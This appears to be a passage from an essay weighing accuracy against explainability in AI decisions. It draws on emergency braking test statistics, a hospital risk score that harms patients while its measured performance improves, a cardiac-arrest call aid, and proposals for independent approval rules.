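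For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins describes a catch-22. A bank employee who checks an AI system's reasons for refusing a loan has to know which reasons are acceptable, such as debt and income, and which are not, such as height and skin colour. If the bank already knows this, Robbins says, it can write the acceptable reasons into ordinary code and has no need for machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions. This is stricter than London's position, because it would exclude even a very accurate model.

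Babic and colleagues show why the catch does not hold. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by their university grades and an entrance test, without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning could find the weights. Pedestrian detection is an even clearer case, because everyone agrees that a car should brake for a person in its path, but nobody can write a rule that recognises a person from pixel values.

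### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues accept that people deserve reasons for some decisions, but distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the action. Suppose a man suspects he has an infection and donates blood to get a free test. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have seen a doctor without putting anyone at risk.

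Post hoc methods are meant to reveal the motivating reasons behind a model's output, but they often fail to. Babic and colleagues want the people responsible for a system to give normative reasons instead, meaning reasons that justify the output. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without investigating what the judge was thinking. A hospital, for example, should justify a patient's low place on a transplant list by citing medical need, the chance of success and the years of life each patient could gain. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody understands it.

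Separating the two kinds of reason is harder than this suggests. Babic and colleagues mention, among other moral commitments, that race should never affect a patient's place on the list. To show that it did not, a hospital needs to know something about how the model reached its ranking. Removing race from the inputs is not enough, because a postcode may carry much of the same information. They also concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

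Knowing what causes a system's behavior matters for safety because it helps predict what the system will do next. Suppose a car's detector has learned to respond to the stripes of a marked crossing, and the car stops for a pedestrian there. The stop is easy to justify because a person was in the road, but that justification gives no reason to expect that the car may hit someone on a road without stripes. Babic and colleagues can reply that they also require reliability, but tests or explanations would then have to establish it.

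### What decision-makers need

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) challenges London's argument by saying that if results are what matter, we should judge the results that people and the AI system achieve together. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from an AI system that was 86% accurate, they were right 53.9% of the time, mainly because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed with the advice.

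People can also rely on AI too much. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants with the help of AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose AI was 75% accurate.

These results show that a more accurate model may not lead to better decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation have made little or no difference in experiments, and suggests that they failed to give people any real understanding. That may be true, and a few explanations designed for a particular task did reduce over-reliance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more optimistic argument that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. For now, the evidence for explanations as a remedy comes from a few successes.

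Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler faults are harder to trace, and people can't challenge the reasoning behind a decision if they don't know what the reasoning was.

Buijsman does not want to ban opaque models, and grants that the argument from results gives no reason to reject one that still leads to better results despite these problems. Hospitals can also avoid many of the problems by using the model for a different task. In one system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the AI suggests which tests to run next. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.

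### People who are refused a scarce resource

Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters when hospitals allocate livers for transplant, because it helps them get the most benefit from a limited supply. But they argue that the procedure must be fair as well as the result. A fair procedure requires that somebody is accountable for the ranking, that people can check it for bias, and that its workings are open to scrutiny, and an opaque model threatens all three.

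Suppose a clerk mistypes a blood-test result and a patient drops 20 places on the list. The hospital could truthfully say that it ranks patients by need and chance of survival, the kind of justification Babic and colleagues recommend, but the patient would still not know that the ranking depended on a wrong number. Showing patients their own data would help, but a patient with hundreds of entries would also need to know which ones mattered. Either an interpretable model or a faithful explanation of an opaque one could identify those entries.

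### The double-standard argument

Demanding a full explanation from a machine looks like a double standard, because people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. London describes a doctor's clinical judgement as opaque to others, and Babic and colleagues compare the human mind to a black box. A driver who brakes for a child cannot say how they recognised the child, and any reason they give later may be a guess.

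The Royal Society replies that important human decisions are usually subject to checks. Patients can get a second opinion, defendants can appeal, and auditors examine how institutions work. AI systems may need similar checks.

This reply supports outside checks more strongly than explanations. An auditor can count an opaque model's mistakes as easily as a doctor's. A second opinion can come from a doctor or a different model, although a copy of the same network would repeat the first answer. Appeals do require explanations, because the person appealing needs reasons to argue against. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to judge.

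There are good reasons to ask for more evidence about a braking network than about a new driver, even though nobody checks a human driver's decisions in the moment before a crash. Examiners know roughly how people see and what they find difficult, so they can learn a lot from a short driving test. One person's bad habit also affects only the people near one car, whereas a fault in a network may be present in every car that runs the software. These differences justify stricter requirements for networks, but developers could meet many of them through better testing.

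### The citizens' juries

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked members of the public to choose. In February 2019, they held one citizens' jury in Manchester and another in Coventry, each with 18 people selected to resemble the population of England. Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted on three imaginary systems for each:

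| Use | Worse than human experts, full explanation | As good as experts, partial explanation | Better than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought that accuracy would save lives and avoid wasted kidneys. In the cases about job applicants and offenders, many wanted explanations so that people could improve their prospects or challenge a biased decision. For offenders, full explanation got the most votes, but not a majority. For job applicants, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle of the three options, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between them.

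The kidney vote seems to count against Rueda and colleagues' argument, because kidneys are scarce and 33 of the 36 jurors were willing to do without an explanation. But the jurors may have been thinking mainly of patients who receive a kidney. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A patient who is repeatedly passed over might still want an explanation.

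The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The jurors had to accept the accuracy figures as given, but a real hospital would first have to establish that the opaque system was better.

A separate survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to set a slider between accuracy and explainability for five uses of AI. It found that people value explainability but give priority to accuracy. Such findings matter for public policy because they show what people would accept, but they don't settle what is right. Babic and colleagues argue that popular support doesn't settle moral questions in general, since slavery was wrong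 however many people supported it.

### Which arguments apply to emergency braking?

Nobody receives reasons for an emergency braking system's decisions. At ten images a second, its network may have to judge 36,000 times an hour whether a pedestrian is ahead. Babic and colleagues think it would make no sense to demand a justification for every prediction when a system makes so many.

Buijsman's evidence about people who misuse advice has little bearing on the braking itself, because nobody reviews the network's output before the car acts. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI. Emergency braking is also autonomous, but comparing it with medicine is misleading because a doctor can usually provide a useful check on a decision, whereas a human supervisor could not check an emergency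 stop in time. Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes does apply, because engineers must find out why a car failed to brake.

On a strict reading of Robbins's rule, machine learning should not make braking decisions, because a wrong one can kill and so the decision needs an explanation. That would rule out learned pedestrian detectors, even though they prevent injuries. The mole example suggests a better reading. People ask drivers why they braked so late, but not how they recognised a pedestrian. A manufacturer could likewise use a network to recognise pedestrians, as long as the manufacturer can defend the rule that determines when the car brakes.

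The comparison with drugs fails on consent, because a patient can usually refuse lithium but a pedestrian cannot refuse to share the road with cars that use a neural network to brake. The patient who takes the risk is also the one who may benefit, while the benefits of automatic braking are uneven. The PARTS data show a much smaller reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists than in front-to-rear crashes.

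The new risk that an automatic braking system creates depends on how it fails. If it misses a pedestrian while the driver is still paying attention, the pedestrian is no worse off than if the car had no such system. If it brakes when nothing is in the way (phantom braking), it creates a new danger, partly for people in the car behind, who did not choose the system. A driverless car has no attentive driver to fall back on, so its manufacturer is also responsible for the risk of missed pedestrians.

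Explaining the network to bystanders would not make up for their lack of consent, because a pedestrian who learned which image features the detector uses would face the same risk. Bystanders have a stronger claim to a justification of the risk than to an explanation of the network. The manufacturer should be able to say how many missed activations it accepted to reduce phantom braking, what evidence supports its figures, and whether children or wheelchair users face more danger than others. These are human choices and measurable results, so the manufacturer can account for them even if the network is opaque.

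Bystanders cannot each consent to the risk, so a public authority has to decide for them how much is acceptable. Bystanders can judge that decision only if they can see the evidence for it.

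## When should the less explainable system be preferred?

A carmaker's choice between an explainable braking system and an opaque one depends on how many emergencies each system misses, how certain those numbers are, and how much harm the mistakes do.

### Two systems on the test track

The explainable system misses 30 of 10,000 test emergencies (0.30%), and the opaque system misses 2 of 1,000 (0.20%). The opaque system's lower rate may be due to chance, because a system with a true miss rate of 0.30% would miss two or fewer of 1,000 test emergencies 42% of the time.

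To allow for luck, engineers can calculate a 95% upper bound for each system. This is the miss rate at which a result at least as good as the one they observed would occur only 5% of the time.

| System | Misses | Tests | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable | 30 | 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.41% |
| Opaque | 2 | 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.63% |
| Opaque, after more tests | 20 | 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.29% |

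The bound of 0.63% doesn't mean that the opaque system is worse, only that engineers have tested it less. After 10,000 tests its bound is lower than the explainable system's, but the evidence that it is really better is still weak. When both systems have had the same number of tests, and m₁ and m₂ are their misses, a simple measure of the evidence is

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(m₁ + m₂)

This divides the difference by the typical size of a difference due to chance. Here z is 10/√50, or about 1.4, and two equally good systems would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five. If the systems instead miss 300 and 200 emergencies in 100,000 tests each, the observed miss rates are unchanged, but z is about 4.5. Chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so the case for the opaque system is now strong.

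Engineers can get stronger evidence from fewer tests by running both systems on the same scenes and counting only the emergencies that one system missed and the other handled. Suppose that in the 10,000 tests, both systems missed the same 18 emergencies, only the explainable system missed another 12, and only the opaque system missed another two. Then z = (12 − 2)/√(12 + 2), or about 2.7. Engineers should also look closely at the two emergencies that only the opaque system missed, because the carmaker would introduce those failures by switching to it.

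### False activations and severity

Strong evidence about missed emergencies isn't enough to choose between the systems. Suppose the carmaker tracks both over enough driving to include 100,000 emergencies. The opaque system misses fewer overall, but it misses more pedestrians and brakes more often for no reason. The last three rows of the table give total harm, counting one false activation as one unit, under different assumptions about how harmful a miss is.

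| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies with a car ahead | 280 | 140 |
| Missed emergencies with a pedestrian | 20 | 60 |
| False activations | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harm if any miss counts as 10 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm if any miss counts as 30 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harm if a missed car counts as 30 and a missed pedestrian as 300 | 15,400 | 25,200 |

If all misses are equally harmful, the opaque system is better only when a miss does more than 20 times as much harm as a false activation. If missing a pedestrian is much worse than missing a car, the explainable system is better even though it misses 100 more emergencies.

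The best available evidence suggests that a false activation usually does little harm, though nobody has a precise figure. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes an investigation, covering 295,125 Honda cars, into allegations that cars braked with nothing in the way. Three of the 475 reports alleged a crash. The share of false activations that cause crashes is probably even lower, since drivers are more likely to report a false activation if it causes a crash.

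MITRE (2025), the research organisation that analyses the PARTS data, found that cars with emergency braking were hit from behind about as often as other cars or less often. If phantom braking caused many crashes, they would be hit more often. The finding is reassuring about current cars, but it doesn't show that a system that brakes falsely three times as often would be safe. In its proposal to delay the braking rule, NHTSA asked for more data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

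The harm also depends on the vehicle. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) studied false activations in city buses, where sudden braking could throw standing passengers to the floor. The better system for a car could therefore be the worse one for a bus.

### Outputs that people can check

These comparisons are possible only because somebody can tell whether a braking decision was right. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) separates AI outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. A biopsy can verify that a mole is cancerous, and winning a game of chess can show that a strange move was good. But nobody can verify that a hiring program chose the best candidate, because a rejected applicant might have done better in the job.

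Robbins argues that explaining a verifiable output has no ethical value, since a doctor who can order a biopsy does not need to know why software flagged a mole. When an output cannot be verified, people need to judge the considerations behind it. But Robbins thinks post hoc explanations cannot reveal those considerations, because nobody can check how well they translate the model's patterns into human terms. Robbins therefore recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to interpret the result.

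The distinction is useful, but the timing of the check also matters. A doctor can check a diagnosis with a biopsy before treating the patient, but people may discover that a car's system missed a pedestrian only when the car crashes. Engineers therefore have to check a large sample of braking decisions in advance and rely on the error rate they find.

Robbins's claim about ethical value also seems too strong. It concerns people who use single outputs, and Robbins accepts that explanations can give researchers hypotheses to test. An explanation that leads an engineer to discover that a detector relies on crossing stripes may save lives, even though every detection is verifiable. The randomisation tests for saliency maps also show that engineers can check explanations to some extent.

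### Conditions that favour each system

An opaque system is the better choice if it clearly does less expected harm and these conditions hold:

- People can check outcomes, such as whether the car touched the dummy.
- Engineers can state the requirements precisely, including a limit on false activations.
- The tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.
- Nobody could act on an explanation in time to prevent harm.
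- A monitor limits the damage when the model is wrong.
- The manufacturer learns about failures in use and repairs them.

Checkable outcomes, clear requirements and realistic tests matter most, because without them the measured error rates mean little. A monitor and good reporting can make up for some gaps in the tests, but only for harms that the monitor's rules cover or that somebody notices. If there is no time to use an explanation, the explainable system loses one advantage, but this is not evidence that the opaque system is safe.

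The explainable system is easier to justify when data are scarce. If a hospital has 300 past cases of a rare disease and a model gets them all right, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about 1%. Doctors can at least compare a readable model with what they know about the disease. A similar problem arises when conditions change, because old test results stop applying. If the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, staff can look up which parts of a readable model depend on the affected measurements.

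Explanations are also more valuable when the people affected are entitled to challenge a decision, and when users have time to judge each case. Without an explanation, users have little basis for accepting or rejecting an output.

A single fault can affect every vehicle in a fleet, which is another reason to prefer an explainable system. Many of the Honda owners who complained to NHTSA said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. If engineers can read the braking logic, they can check whether a car did what its designers intended, and they may find the fault before any car leaves the factory. Cars with a readable system still share its faults. With either kind of system, a manufacturer can reduce the danger by sending each update to a small fraction of its cars first.

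### Emergency braking

Emergency braking meets most of the conditions for preferring an opaque system. Engineers can see whether the car stopped in time, regulators have written precise requirements, and a driver could not use an explanation during the stop. The PARTS data also show a large benefit on the road, which is greatest in car models from 2021 to 2023, according to MITRE.

The weakest point is how well the tests match real emergencies, especially those involving pedestrians. NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. Its rule tests for adults in the dark but for children only in daylight. Suppose the opaque system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 0.5% at night, while the explainable one misses 0.3% at any time. In a test with equal numbers of day and night scenes, both would miss 0.3%. If 77% of the scenes were at night, the opaque system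 would miss about 0.41%, and the explainable system would be the better choice.

Only the pedestrian detector has to be opaque. This is a reasonable choice if the detector has passed tests in darkness and bad weather, with separate results for children and other groups.

### A supervised driving assistant

A driving assistant that steers and brakes while a person watches the road is harder to judge. When the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so a low crash rate may reflect good drivers rather than a good assistant. Engineers can simulate the seconds after each takeover, but their conclusions then depend on the simulation's accuracy.

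A more reliable assistant can also make the driver less attentive. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is

(failures per kilometre) × (share that the driver does not correct)

Suppose a driving assistant fails once every 1,000 km and the driver doesn't correct 1% of those failures, so one failure goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. A better assistant fails only once every 5,000 km, but the driver has stopped paying close attention and doesn't correct 10% of the failures. One failure then goes uncorrected every 50,000 km, twice as often as before.

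Manufacturers therefore need to test the car and driver together. The driver needs to know beforehand where the assistant tends to fail, as the safety driver in the CW-Net tests learned about cyclists. An opaque assistant can still be the right choice if the manufacturer can describe those weaknesses from test results and has put in place a monitor and a check on the driver's attention. If the manufacturer can't describe a pattern in the failures, the driver can't prepare for them. The manufacturer should then use a system whose limits it can explain, or restrict the assistant to roads where it has proved reliable.

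### A hospital risk score

A hospital risk score that predicts an outcome such as death is harder to check than it seems, because doctors use the prediction to choose a treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

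In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To avoid treating people in vain, it starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose the two groups are equally large. Before the change, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Afterwards, survival is still 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones. Overall survival drops from 50% to 40%, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

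Retraining can make the harm worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO they die, and a model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients.

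If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the most helpful models may therefore appear the least accurate.

An interpretable model does not solve this problem. The cancer model has only one input, so anyone can understand it, but it still harms patients. The hospital needs to know how each patient would do with and without the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use the model or not, then compare how patients fare. Such trials are expensive and can take years, so the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

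An interpretable score is the safer default until a trial shows that patients do better with the opaque one. Doctors have time to question the score, patients may want to challenge a refusal of treatment, and conditions change as treatments improve. The interpretable score is only modestly safer, because doctors must still notice when a sensible-looking prediction is a bad guide to treatment.

### An emergency-call aid

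*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of an opaque model that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

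Among confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the alerts did not make recognition faster. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 extra ambulances with lights and sirens. Following every alert is therefore worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest does more than about 28 times as much harm as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. That seems likely unless ambulances are so scarce that other patients have to wait.

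In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) consider what would happen if the same software highlighted the words that triggered an alert. They argue that without an explanation, dispatchers can only obey the alert or ignore it, so the software does not really support their judgement. With a valid explanation that they could grasp quickly, dispatchers might be able to pick out the false alerts.

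This is plausible, but Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts. Poor training and the many false alarms may have contributed. Hildt also reports that the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, though the model missed fewer. This weakens the worry that dispatchers who relied on the model would miss many patients they would otherwise have recognised.

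Dispatchers can also check an alert more quickly by questioning the caller than by reading an explanation. Under the protocol Amann and colleagues describe, they are already supposed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is direct evidence of whether the alert is right, while a list of highlighted words shows only what the software reacted to. It is therefore reasonable to use an opaque aid to prompt that question.

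But the evidence does not yet support routine use. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI for emergency calls and dispatch. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere. A service whose callers or accents differ from those in the studies would need to run its own tests before using such a model.

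### Stopping developers from choosing convenient evidence

A critic could object that conditions like these let developers justify whatever they want to sell. A company with good test results can argue that only outcomes matter, and one with poor results can offer explanations instead. In the comparison of braking systems, the maker of the opaque system could count all misses equally, while its competitor could count a missed pedestrian ten times as heavily as a missed car, and each could call its calculation a fair measure of harm.

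A company can also keep testing until it gets the result it wants. If two systems are equally safe, one comparison has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage for the system the company prefers. The chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons does so is about 40%.

This is a good objection, and the best protection is to settle the terms before testing starts. The public authority, not the company, should decide how much each kind of harm counts, because that is a judgement about whose safety matters. It should also set the number of tests and the highest acceptable miss rate for each group of road users. An independent laboratory can then run both systems on scenes that neither developer has seen and publish every result.

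The Copenhagen trial had some of these protections but not others. Two of the people behind the software led the trial, and they registered it publicly only in August 2019, almost a year after it began. But they assigned calls at random and published a result that was disappointing for their own software, and the analysts did not know which group each call was in.

Rules also have to cover inconclusive results. One option is to keep the explainable system, if it meets the same safety limits, unless the opaque one proves better. This makes it harder to win approval with weak evidence, but if the opaque system is better, people will be hurt while the authority waits for proof. Delay can do serious harm in this field. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its braking rule would save at least 362 lives a year. The road-safety group that Perez quotes finds it confounding that the government would postpone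 the rule while speeding up the arrival of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

Amann and colleagues oppose general laws that require explanations or ban particular kinds of algorithm, and want an approval process suited to software that changes often. If a braking system had promising but incomplete results, an authority could allow it in a limited number of cars and set a date by which the manufacturer must supply the missing evidence or withdraw the system.
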